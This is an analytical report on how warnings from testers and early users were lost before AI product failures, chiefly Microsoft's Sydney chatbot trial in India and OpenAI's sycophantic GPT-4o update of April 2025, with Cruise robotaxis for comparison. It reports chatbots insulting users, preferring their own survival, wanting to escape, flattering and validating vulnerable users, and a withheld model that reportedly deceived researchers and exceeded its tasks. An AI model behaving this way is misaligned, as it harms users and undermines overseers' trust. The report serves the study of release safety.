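# Tester and early-user warnings discounted before AI product failures

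## What counts as a warning before release, and where it can be lost

Before a company offers an AI product to everyone, it usually scores the product on tests, lets staff try it and shows it to a small group of users. Any of these steps can reveal problems, and companies have sometimes gone ahead despite them. According to Fortune (2023), a user in India complained on a Microsoft support forum in November 2022 that Sydney, a chatbot the company was testing, had replied "you are irrelevant and doomed", and three months later the chatbot in Microsoft's new Bing search engine was giving journalists similar answers. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI recounts that it released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025 although some of its own testers thought the model felt slightly off, and that it withdrew the update within days because the model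 flattered users and fed their anger and doubts. Cruise, a robotaxi company in San Francisco, kept its driverless cars on the road in 2023 after its staff had recorded that the cars might not take enough care around children. In October of that year, one of the cars ran over a woman and dragged her along the street.

A pre-release warning is a report of a possible fault, made before the company decides to release a product, widen its use or keep it running. Widening and continuing count as release decisions because AI products seldom have a single launch day. OpenAI shipped five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after the model's release, and a robotaxi company decides every morning whether to send its cars out.

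### The stages before release

Companies' checks differ, but they follow much the same order everywhere, starting with tests that involve no users and ending with the general public. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update describes the checks the company ran in spring 2025, which included most of the stages below.

An offline evaluation is a scored test run on a fixed set of questions or scenarios, without live users. OpenAI ran such tests on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and treated the scores as a proxy for how useful people would find the model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this stage "model testing", and in the glossary of a pilot evaluation programme named ARIA, NIST (2025) defines the "tester" at this stage as a pre-defined set of prompts. No person is using the product who could feel uneasy about it, so a score becomes a warning only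 if the engineer who reads it thinks it looks wrong and tells someone. The scores also do not cover faults that nobody wrote a question for.

At the next stage, people test the product, as expert testers and red teams. An expert tester, usually on staff, tries the product by hand and judges its behaviour from experience. OpenAI calls these sessions "vibe checks" and gives them to experienced model designers who know the Model Spec, the company's written description of how its models should behave. Such a tester can report a fault that has no name yet, but a report like "it feels off" is hard to compare with numerical scores.

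A red team has the narrower job of making the system fail or misbehave before release. NIST's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) classifies red teams by who is on them. Members of the public bring their own experience and do better in large groups. Specialists in a field such as medicine or cybersecurity can recognise dangerous answers that a layperson would miss. Some teams combine the two, for example by having specialists rework prompts that the public wrote, and some pair people with an AI system that generates attacks. NIST also advises organisations to analyse red-team results further before using them in decisions. This is sensible, but it puts someone else between the person who saw the fault and the person who decides. OpenAI reserved red teaming for its most advanced models and for risky new kinds of product, so a routine update could go out without it.

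Outsiders try the product next. In a limited trial, a company gives it to some members of the public, its early users, who can complain in their own words if they find somewhere to do so. In an A/B test, some users get the new version and others the old, and the company compares their behaviour or ratings. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Participants can press a button, but the company looks at the average, so someone who found one conversation alarming and twenty others pleasant contributes mostly positive feedback.

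These stages can give different results for the same application. NIST's ARIA pilot put chatbots through fixed prompts, red teaming and field testing (ordinary use by human testers in realistic settings) and scored the risk at each level from 0 to 10, where 10 is worst. One meal-planning application scored 6.30 on fixed prompts, 3.39 under red teaming and 2.80 in the field. A travel-planning application scored best on fixed prompts, at 0.72, compared with 2.88 under red teaming and 2.36 in the field. These are example results from a small pilot, and NIST cautions against comparing one application's scores with another's. Within each application, though, the scores differ enough that a team with only one of the three results would have had a poor idea of the other two.

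The release gate is the point at which a named person or body approves or refuses the release. People at earlier stages can object, but only at the gate can an objection lead to a refusal. Whether it does depends largely on whether it is a blocking concern, meaning a finding that by rule stops a release until someone resolves it. In spring 2025, OpenAI's blocking evaluations dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might do with the model. The company also measured hallucination (confident false statements) and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to stop a launch. Two equally serious findings could therefore have quite different effects on the release decision.

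After the gate, many companies use a staged rollout, releasing the product in steps and watching what happens. Ordinary users, support staff, journalists and the engineers who monitor the system can all raise warnings at this stage, and these still count because the company has yet to decide whether to continue. The stage may be short. OpenAI rolled out the GPT-4o update over two days, watched it for two more, and then needed about 24 hours to restore the old version. For a robotaxi service, by contrast, the stage has no natural end.

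### Four ways to lose a warning

A discounted warning is one that existed before the release decision and did not change it. The term does not imply blame, because a company may hear a warning, weigh it fairly, release the product and turn out to be right.

Safety engineers can describe this kind of breakdown using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards in complex systems. In STPA, a controller acts on a process, receives feedback about it, and chooses its actions based on its beliefs about the process and a decision rule. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which adapts the method to AI, notes that the controller may be an algorithm, a person or an organisation. For a release, the controller is whoever decides whether the product goes out, the process is the product in use, and warnings are part of the feedback. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) lists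 the ways a controller ends up doing the wrong thing, and four of them correspond closely to what happens to testers' warnings.

A warning may never reach the people who decide. The handbook singles out the danger that a controller will assume a default value when it receives no feedback. Managers do this when they take silence to mean satisfaction. *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that, after the Bing chatbot's troubles, a Microsoft executive wrote that Sydney had run in several markets for a year "with no one complaining", and later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. Others at the company may have known, since The Star (2023) reported that Microsoft had spent months tuning its models to fix aggressive replies of the kind users had posted in November. One department of a large company can know about a problem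 while another does not, so the test is whether the warning reached the people with the power to refuse the release.

A warning can also reach the people who could act on it and be misunderstood. The handbook describes a controller that receives correct feedback but misreads or ignores it, perhaps because it is busy or because the information does not fit its picture of the situation. The sociologist Barry Turner found the same problem in the histories of industrial disasters. *Barry Turner*, a review of his work, lists causes that include rigid beliefs, a habit of disregarding complaints from outsiders, and "decoy" problems, which draw attention away from a larger one. A large number of warnings does not solve this by itself. An article in The Conversation recalls that the French bank Société Générale failed to act on 75 red flags over 18 months while a single trader ran up losses of about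 €4.9 billion. Misunderstanding can also happen lower in an organization. The Microsoft representative who answered one complaint about Sydney wrote that she was not sure she understood the post, and support staff are unlikely to pass on a complaint that puzzles them.

In the third case, decision-makers understand the warning but judge that other evidence outweighs it. The *STPA Handbook* describes a controller resolving conflicting information incorrectly, though often the mistake is clear only afterwards. The GPT-4o update fits mainly here. OpenAI's managers knew that some expert testers had doubts, weighed those doubts against good test scores and favourable user ratings, and released the update. Nobody had yet told them that the doubts were about sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests, so the update also involved some of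 the second kind of loss.

Finally, a company may fully believe a warning but accept the danger as a known hazard, meaning one it has identified and recorded but not removed. It carries on because it thinks the event is rare enough or the repair is close enough. The Cruise staff's concern about children is an example. The handbook describes a similar case in which an aircraft's braking system behaves abnormally and the crew receive a fault indication, but they leave the system on because their procedures do not tell them to switch it off. Unlike the crew, Cruise could write its own procedures.

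The right repair for such a process depends on whether a warning never reached the people who could act on it or reached them and was discounted. A better complaints form would not have helped OpenAI's testers, because their managers had already heard them. Giving testers a veto would have made no difference to a forum user in India whose post had not reached those testers.

### Warnings, failures and the cases nobody hears about

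Whether a warning was right is separate from whether anyone acted on it. For released products, there are four possible combinations of warning and outcome.

| | The product failed | The product did not fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone had warned** | Warned failure | False alarm |
| **Nobody had warned** | Unwarned failure | Clean release |

Public cases come almost entirely from the top left cell, where a warning was followed by a failure. After a failure, reporters, lawyers and sometimes the company's own investigators look for earlier warnings, and they often find one. Nobody investigates an update that a tester disliked but users were happy with. The public record does little to correct this. In 2024 NIST wrote that no formal channels existed for reporting AI incidents, and that public databases chose what to track ad hoc, sometimes by the amount of media coverage. Even a complete register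 of incidents would leave out the right-hand column, where no failure occurred.

Stories about ignored warnings don't show how well warnings predict failure. Suppose two companies each make 100 releases, and each has four failures that a tester had warned about. Testers objected to five releases at the first company and 40 at the second, but the public sees the same four stories from both. Holding back every release that drew an objection would have delayed one good product at the first company and 36 at the second. Now suppose the second company also had six failures among the 60 releases that drew no objection. Its releases would then have failed 10% of the time with or without a warning, so the objections would have had no predictive value, even though each of the four stories would seem to show that the company had ignored its experts.

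The known cases show how an organisation can lose a warning, since one well-documented case is enough for that, but they are very poor evidence of how often testers are right. Hindsight bias, the tendency to find an outcome more foreseeable once it has happened, makes that even harder to judge.

The table leaves out warnings that companies heeded. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a model named GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relayed reports that the model had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks in internal testing. Because the model was never released, nobody can check whether the decision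 averted a serious failure or the warning was a false alarm.

The table's top left cell is also hard to apply, because a warning can concern one fault and the product can fail through another. Sydney's early users complained of hostile replies, and the public later got hostile replies too. At Cruise, the warning concerned how the cars handled children, which matches the later failure much less closely. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2024) describes how a human-driven vehicle threw a woman into the robotaxi's path in October 2023. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped. It then failed to detect that she was underneath and pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her more than 20 feet. Better handling of children would not have enabled the car to detect an adult beneath it. Taking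 the cars off the road over the known hazard would have prevented this crash, but only because it would have prevented every crash. If we consider only the warning about children, the dragging counts as an unwarned failure.

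## Collecting complaints from early users: Microsoft's Sydney test in India

Sydney was Microsoft's code name for a chat feature in its Bing search engine. The company tested it on the public long before the launch that made it famous. Microsoft says it began testing in India in late 2020 with "earlier models". MobileSyrup's *Microsoft has reportedly been testing its Bing AI chatbot "for years"* (2023), which relays reporting by The Verge, dates the first public tests inside Bing to 2021, in a small number of countries that reportedly included Indonesia.

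### The forum thread of November 2022

On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that an AI chatbot called "Sidney" was misbehaving. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) describes the exchange Gupta posted, in which the chatbot "became rude" after a comparison with a robot named Sofia. When Gupta warned that the behaviour might have to be reported, the chatbot replied that this was "a useless action" and that "No one will listen to you or believe you." When Gupta brought up sharing screenshots, it called the attempt futile and said Gupta was "either delusional or paranoid".

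The thread also shows someone asking the chatbot how to give feedback through it. Bloomberg reported that the chatbot replied, "I do not learn or change from your feedback." Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, quotes more of the reply, including "You cannot feedback me anything." The chatbot had no information about how Microsoft handled complaints, but a user could easily have mistaken its answer for the company's.

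Other people added their own experiences. Futurism describes a post dated 5 December in which the chatbot insisted that Parag Agrawal was still Twitter's chief executive and accused a user of spreading disinformation for saying that Elon Musk now owned the company. Another user, whom Matsakis quotes, wrote, "I think this bot either needs to be removed or fixed completely." The Microsoft representative who answered questions on the forum asked whether the post was about Bing.

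Neither Fortune nor Futurism could confirm that the transcripts were genuine, but there is stronger evidence for their dates. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have known about Bing Chat's unhinged responses months ago* checked the thread's history and found that nobody had edited the original question or the replies since they were posted. A hoaxer in November 2022 would have had to guess both the code name and the manner of a chatbot that Microsoft had not yet announced.

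### The launch and the limit on chat length

Microsoft announced the new Bing in early February 2023 and opened a preview to a limited set of users. After the first week, with testers in more than 169 countries, the company reported a 77% approval rate. It also conceded that users could provoke Bing into replies that did not match its "designed tone". Then the New York Times published a conversation on its front page in which the chatbot told the columnist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it loved him. It told another user that if it had to choose between their survival and its own, it would probably choose its own.

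Jordi Ribas, the Microsoft vice president in charge of search and AI, blamed very long conversations, which he wrote could confuse the underlying model and lead to answers "in a tone that we did not intend". Microsoft at first limited users to five inputs per conversation and 50 messages a day, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service*. Bing also began to decline questions about its feelings or about Sydney. The five-input limit was tight for a product built around conversation, and Microsoft was soon working to raise it, but the company was able to impose it within days.

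Microsoft's executives defended the decision to test in public. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told Roose that such behaviour "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Yusuf Mehdi, who ran consumer marketing, made a similar argument, quoted in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024): "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." Staff testers do mostly try what they have thought of, and it may take many strangers to find a fault that appears only in a long, odd conversation. But public testing is worth its risks only if the company collects what users report. The trial in India was already outside the lab, and its users had found the fault and described it in writing more than two months before the launch.

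Mikhail Parakhin, Microsoft's chief executive for advertising and web services, wrote on Sunday 19 February that nobody had complained about Sydney, adding that there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type". The next day Ben Schmidt, a vice president at the information-mapping firm Nomic, used the social network Mastodon to draw attention to Gupta's thread. Parakhin later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases in its analysis.

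He may well have believed what he wrote. The thread was on a general support forum, its title spelled the code name differently from how Microsoft did, and the employee who replied did not recognise the product. The best evidence that anyone else at the company knew is Bloomberg's report of months of tuning. The article's only support for that is a company statement that "We continue to tune our techniques", which would be true of almost any chatbot.

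### Microsoft's account of its safety work

A Microsoft spokesperson said the "insights" gathered from the trial in India "helped to inform our work with the new Bing preview". The company has also published a good deal about its preparations for the launch, including a case study on the new Bing in *Governing AI*, a 2023 policy paper written for Indian readers. According to the paper, nearly 350 employees were working on responsible AI, and the company had carried out roughly 600 special reviews of sensitive uses of AI since 2019.

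A paper that Microsoft prepared for the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit describes the safety work on Bing. Microsoft and OpenAI began by red-teaming the underlying model. Before the limited preview, experts from several disciplines attacked the finished application in numerous rounds, while another group used it normally to look for potential harm. Engineers built partly automated measurements of harmful content, claims not supported by a source, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's restrictions, and planned to rerun the measurements whenever the product changed. To manage the remaining risks, the company released Bing in stages, filtered its output, gave the model standing instructions and, to reduce "conversational drift", limited the number of exchanges per session.

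This was a substantial programme, and the testers without hostile intent were the people who might have encountered Sydney's hostility. However, Microsoft introduced the limit on exchanges only after the public had encountered it. Microsoft also says it added new measurements when red teamers or preview users found new problems, but its account of the Bing work does not mention the users in India. Neither that account nor the spokesperson's statement identifies a test, filter or instruction that came out of the Indian trial. The insights may have been real but about something else, such as which searches people wanted to chat about.

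Matsakis excuses Parakhin and his colleagues for overlooking some forum posts, but argues that they should have known how easily chatbots go wrong when users provoke them. Microsoft had already seen this happen with Tay, a Twitter chatbot that it took offline in 2016 after less than 24 hours of racist and sexist messages. It seems fair to forgive the executives for missing the posts, but harder to forgive whoever ran the trial, since finding out what users thought of the chatbot was presumably part of the job.

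### OpenAI's advice and the safety board

Microsoft reportedly had a warning from OpenAI as well as Gupta's thread. According to TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI's Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal article, OpenAI advised Microsoft early in 2023 to slow down, saying that inadequately trained versions of its technology could give Bing's users strange replies. Microsoft went ahead, and told TheWrap that it "doesn't comment on rumors or speculation".

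If the report is accurate, this warning, unlike Gupta's, came from the people who had built the model, described the likely fault and went to the company that was about to release it. Microsoft heard it and decided that other things mattered more. The company may also have had some reason to discount OpenAI's advice to slow down, because OpenAI was its supplier and partner but ChatGPT competed with Bing for the same users.

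The other reported warning concerns the Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft and OpenAI set up together. The board reviews powerful new models before release, using files in which staff record the risks they have found, the tests they have run and the protections they have added. Microsoft says that the board's processes date from 2021 and that it used them to review GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the new Bing. The board is separate from OpenAI's board of directors, which was also involved in these events.

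Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, made the first detailed public allegation in a June 2024 New York Times article. He said that in 2022 Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India, which some OpenAI employees believed contained the unreleased GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval first. He said the board learned of the tests through a series of reports that Bing was "acting strangely toward users", and then did nothing to stop the wider release. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, disputed this, saying that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved Microsoft's first GPT-4 release in early 2023.

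Windows Central relays a Wall Street Journal report that also described a trial of GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. In April 2026 the New Yorker described the episode in an article on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Zvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes the passage. An employee took Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, aside as she was leaving a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning that Microsoft had released a model there before completing a required safety review. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, said the matter was "kind of completely ignored". According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, OpenAI had also advised against the trial.

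Kokotajlo's account suggests that an unread forum was not Microsoft's only problem. If reports of strange behaviour reached the safety board in 2022, a body created to review releases knew about the fault, or a similar one, before the launch. However, he was repeating what others had told him, and nobody has published the reports, so it is unclear whether they included complaints like Gupta's.

The companies and their critics disagree most about which model the Indian users had. In 2023 Microsoft spoke only of "earlier models", and in 2024 Shaw ruled out OpenAI's models altogether. Madhyamam reports that Microsoft later reversed itself and confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. The New Yorker adds to the confusion by calling the model "an early version of ChatGPT". Microsoft's confirmation does not establish which model Gupta used, because the trial ran for about two years on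 more than one model, and Microsoft could have given some users GPT-4 and the rest an older model.

How much the complaint should have counted depends on which model Gupta was using. If it was an older model, Microsoft could reasonably have thought that the thread described a product it was about to replace, and that the new one needed its own tests. If it was GPT-4, the thread described nearly the same product that launched, and the review that Microsoft reportedly skipped was meant to catch such faults. The close similarity between the November and February replies suggests that Gupta's model was closely related to the one that launched, though different models can reply in a similar style if a company gives them the same instructions.

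Microsoft has since withdrawn a model over a missed safety test, without first requiring proof that the model was dangerous. In April 2024, its researchers in Beijing published an open-source model and removed it within hours. According to a report excerpted on Slashdot, they explained that they had "accidentally missed" a required safety test, and by then the Deployment Safety Board had to approve any model before publication. However, withdrawing a research model is much easier than halting a trial of a flagship product.

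### Setting up a channel for complaints

Gupta's complaint reached only a public forum and one Microsoft staff member. Five arrangements, all fairly easy to set up, would have made it much more likely to go further.

A trial needs one channel for complaints, with a named person who reads it every working day. The channel should be a fixed button or address in the interface, outside the chatbot's control, because people will otherwise ask the chatbot how to complain and may get an answer like Gupta's. Participants also need to know that they are in a trial. According to Madhyamam's summary, Indian users tried GPT-4 without knowing it. Someone who thinks they are using a finished search engine will go to ordinary customer support, if they complain at all. The person reading complaints should therefore also search the company's forums and social media, including for misspellings of the product's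 name such as "Sidney".

Support staff must know that the trial exists. A short notice is enough, with the code name, the countries, a screenshot and an address for forwarding complaints. Companies sometimes keep trials secret from competitors and may not want to brief a whole support department. They can instead tell staff to send any complaint about a product they do not recognise to a particular team. The representative in the Sydney thread could have followed that rule without having heard of Sydney.

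Each complaint should include the conversation, the date, the model version and the instructions the model was running under. Journalists could not tell whether Gupta's transcript was genuine, but Microsoft could have checked it in minutes with a log. It could also have seen which model Gupta was using and how long the conversation had run before the tone changed. By comparing several logs, Microsoft might have identified long chats as the trigger before the launch, when a cap would have been less embarrassing. Conversations can contain private information, so users should have to give permission before the button attaches them, and few people should be able to open them.

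Staff should sort complaints by severity as well as frequency. A list ranked only by frequency puts slow loading and wrong opening hours at the top and a single report of abuse near the bottom. The Sydney thread included both a factual error about who ran Twitter and a chatbot telling a user "You are alone and powerless". The factual error may well be the more common fault, but the second reply could harm someone already in despair. A workable rule is that a person reads every complaint in the most serious class on the day it arrives. Staff should judge severity by what the same reply could do to a more vulnerable user, since the complainant may be angry about something trivial or calm about something dangerous.

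In some serious complaints, the user will turn out to have provoked the chatbot. Gupta had compared it to a rival robot and threatened to report it, and a sceptical engineer could have set the complaint aside for that reason. It makes more sense to record the provocation and keep the complaint in its category, because the public will provoke the product too. When they did so in February, Microsoft described "social entertainment" as a new use for chat, although users in India had been arguing with Sydney in November.

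Finally, the company should reply to each person who complains. It should confirm what it received, ask for any missing information, and later explain whether staff could reproduce the fault and what they decided. People who hear nothing have little reason to report the next problem, which may be worse. Replies also leave a record of each complaint and its outcome, which executives can check before saying publicly that there were no complaints. That record still has to reach someone with the power to stop a release, and even warnings sent directly to executives have failed to do so.

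### How many cases one complaint stands for

A few complaints can mean that many more users have met a fault, though companies tend to read them as a sign of a small problem. Suppose, to use invented but plausible figures, that 10,000 people try a chatbot, 0.5% of them meet a serious fault, and 2% of those complain. Fifty people meet the fault (10,000 × 0.005), but the company can expect only one complaint (50 × 0.02).

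The company may not get even one. Each participant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of both meeting the fault and reporting it, so the chance that nobody does is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 10,000 times, or about 37%. More than a third of such trials would end with no complaints at all about a fault that had affected fifty people. The result depends heavily on how willing people are to complain:

| Share of affected users who complain | Expected complaints | Cases behind each complaint | Chance of no complaints |
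|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 10 | 0.7% |
| 2% | 1 | 50 | 37% |
| 0.5% | 0.25 | 200 | 78% |

A trial with an easy, well-advertised way to complain belongs nearer the top of this table, and one that relies on a forum where staff do not recognise the product belongs nearer the bottom. If people complain at the rate in the top row, receiving no complaints is fairly good evidence that the fault is rarer than 0.5%, but at the rate in the bottom row it is close to worthless as evidence. Parakhin's "zero negative feedback" could therefore have been strong evidence or almost none, depending on how easily users in India could reach his team.

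Satisfaction scores would not reveal the fault either. If it changed all fifty affected people's votes from approval to disapproval, the chatbot's approval rate would fall from 77.5% to 77%, and nobody would look into a change that small. The same fault is much easier to see after the launch. Among a million users at the same rates, 5,000 would encounter it and about a hundred would complain, and a few of those might be journalists. The problem would look new to the company, although the product had not changed since the trial.

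At a 2% complaint rate, one complaint suggests an average of fifty cases, but the usual 95% confidence range runs from about one to about 280. The rate is also a guess, and it probably varies with the fault, since people may be readier to report an insult than a wrong date. Outsiders cannot make the same estimate for Gupta's thread without knowing how many people used Sydney in India and how many of them knew where to complain.

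Microsoft could have done better than guess, because a company running a trial can search its own logs. It can take the wording of a single complaint, such as a forum post, look for similar replies in other conversations and have someone read the matches. This might take an engineer an afternoon. If the search finds forty more hostile conversations, the company knows that the complaint was not isolated, and it has a rough complaint rate, one per 41 hostile conversations, to apply to the next report. If a careful search finds nothing, the complaint probably describes a rare event, though a small trial may miss other rare faults.

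## Weighing expert testers against good metrics: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's managers knew of their testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update and released it anyway. OpenAI published its account of the decision on 2 May 2025, a week after the release. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation published that November, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. The two accounts largely agree on what happened but differ on how clear the warning was.

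### From many candidates to one release

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. The service had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement after it withdrew the update.

For the April update, engineers built many versions of the model, each with a slightly different training recipe. They wanted to improve its science, its coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition, and they were also working on its memory of earlier conversations. They A/B tested the handful of versions that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety with some users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The return rate had by then become an important measure for the product team.

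HH also had to pass a vibe check by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of that team said that HH felt off. It pushed too much to keep the conversation going, and it validated users in over-the-top language. According to the Times, the team objected after HH had won the A/B test, when the version already looked like a success. The order may have been less clear-cut, since OpenAI lists hands-on testing before A/B tests when it describes its process.

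OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". The company expected users to find the change fairly subtle and wrote little about it in the release notes.

Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects more worrying examples. When a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully". After an hour's conversation with someone else, by that person's account, the model insisted that the user was a divine messenger.

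By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI's staff had concluded that the model was not behaving as they had expected. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and this quickly reduced the worst of the effect. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, while the ChatGPT teams met in San Francisco to find the cause. The full rollback took about a day because engineers had to keep the service stable, so it would have finished on Tuesday 29 April. By then HH had been in general use for about four days.

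### How the training went wrong

OpenAI adjusts a model like GPT-4o partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Separate signals can reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, whether it follows the Model Spec, and whether users like it. The resulting model depends on how OpenAI weights these signals.

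The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from ChatGPT users. These votes are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But a thumbs-up records only what pleased someone at that moment, and people often like answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and the other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

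Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. An example with invented numbers shows how such changes can still do harm together. Suppose a user describes a poor business plan, and the model can either criticise it or praise it. The primary signal gives the criticism 0.8 and the praise 0.5, while any signal that follows users' tastes gives the criticism 0.4 and the praise 0.9. If engineers add one taste-based signal at a weight of 0.4, the criticism still wins, by 0.96 (0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4) to 0.86 (0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9). If they add two, each at a weight of 0.4, the praise wins by 1.22 to 1.12, even though an engineer testing either signal alone would have found nothing wrong.

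The update also included fresher data and better use of memory. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at the company, on another possible cause: the update launched with a system message "that had unintended behavior effects". If so, the training was only part of the problem, and the fix on Sunday night may have worked quickly because it removed the part caused by the system message.

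The developer Simon Willison, commenting on OpenAI's account, was surprised that the company seemed to be using the votes in this way for the first time, after collecting them for a couple of years. Because the signal was new, OpenAI had good reason to look closely at how HH treated people who wanted approval. The objections came from the testers who did look at HH's manner.

### How clear the warning was

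In OpenAI's account, the warning was vague. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about a change in its tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing of this update.

According to three of the employees who spoke to the Times, Model Behavior set up an internal Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries place this before the release decision. The team's reported complaint that HH validated people in over-the-top language is also close to a definition of sycophancy.

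Both accounts could be true. The people who complained about tone may not have used the channel, or the discussion there may never have made it into the test results that managers saw. A manager could also have heard "it validates people too much" and filed it under tone and style, where a company would normally put a complaint about a chatbot's manner. OpenAI's statement that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy would then be accurate, but it would leave out that testers had described the fault quite well.

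Each account has weaknesses. OpenAI was explaining an embarrassing mistake and had an interest in making the warning sound faint. Still, it volunteered that testers had objected and that managers had overruled them, which outsiders might not have learned otherwise. The employees spoke months later, when everybody knew what had been wrong with HH, and could easily have remembered a vague unease as a diagnosis. But a Slack channel on a named subject is harder to misremember than a feeling, and three people described it. It seems likely that somebody at OpenAI had correctly named the problem before the release, but it is much less certain that the people who approved the release had heard it.

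Some retellings also go further than the Times account. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* says the Model Behavior team warned against the release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team found HH off and discussed why, but not that it asked anyone to hold the update back, and testers can dislike a model while still expecting it to be released.

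OpenAI could settle most of this from its own records, because Slack shows when a channel opened, who joined it and what they wrote. In July 2025, Georgetown Law's list of open questions included who had authorised the release and what internal reports existed about sycophancy. The managers may have read the channel, understood the warning and decided that other evidence outweighed it. But if they had only heard that the model felt off, they overruled a warning they did not fully understand, and asking the testers one more question might have changed their minds.

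### What the evidence could show before the release

The offline evaluations, including those that tested behaviour, generally looked good. They could show that HH had not become worse at measured skills such as mathematics and coding, but not whether it flattered people, because OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The safety evaluations had a similar gap. OpenAI checked the model's answers about suicide and health, but a request for an opinion on a business plan would not have looked like a safety case.

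The A/B test could show that real users liked HH's answers and came back for more. A company should take that seriously, since people usually return to a product because it is useful. But they may also return because they are becoming dependent on it. OpenAI had some reason to consider this. In autumn 2024 it had worked with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a survey of more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and a month-long study of 981 people. The people who used ChatGPT the most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely or unhappy people may talk to a chatbot more, so this does not prove that heavy use harmed them, but it makes a rise in daily use harder to interpret as good news.

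Another problem with the A/B test was that OpenAI had trained HH partly to win thumbs-ups, which were also among the results it used to compare versions. A model that had learned to flatter people for approval would do well on that measure. Managers therefore could not tell from the votes whether the new training signal had made the model more helpful or merely more agreeable.

The expert testers knew the Model Spec, which includes an instruction not to be sycophantic, and they could recognise a fault that no test covered. But they could not say how often HH went wrong, how many people it would affect or whether ordinary users would mind. Their taste could also differ from the public's. When OpenAI released a less validating model in August 2025, some users complained that it was colder and said they felt they had lost a friend. A company that always sided with its testers on tone would sometimes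 make its product worse for its users.

OpenAI describes the choice as whether to hold back an update with positive evaluations and A/B results because of some testers' subjective impressions. Put that way, releasing it was defensible. The only unfavourable sign was an impression that nobody had measured. OpenAI expected a small change and knew how to restore the old version, which it then did within days. It also had no published record of how often its testers' doubts had proved correct.

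A week later, OpenAI called the decision "the wrong call" and wrote that the testers had been picking up on a blind spot in its other evaluations. Users' complaints had proved the testers right by then, but part of the case for heeding them could have been made before the release. If HH did flatter people too much, its scores in mathematics and coding would have been the same, and its user ratings might even have been higher. The testers' warnings were the only evidence the company had about flattery, so good results on other questions, however many, should not have counted against them.

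The ease of a rollback is also a weaker defence than it seems, because restoring the old model fixed the product but did not help a user who had stopped taking medication over the weekend with ChatGPT's approval. Georgetown Law asked how OpenAI, once it knew about such answers, had told the people who received them.

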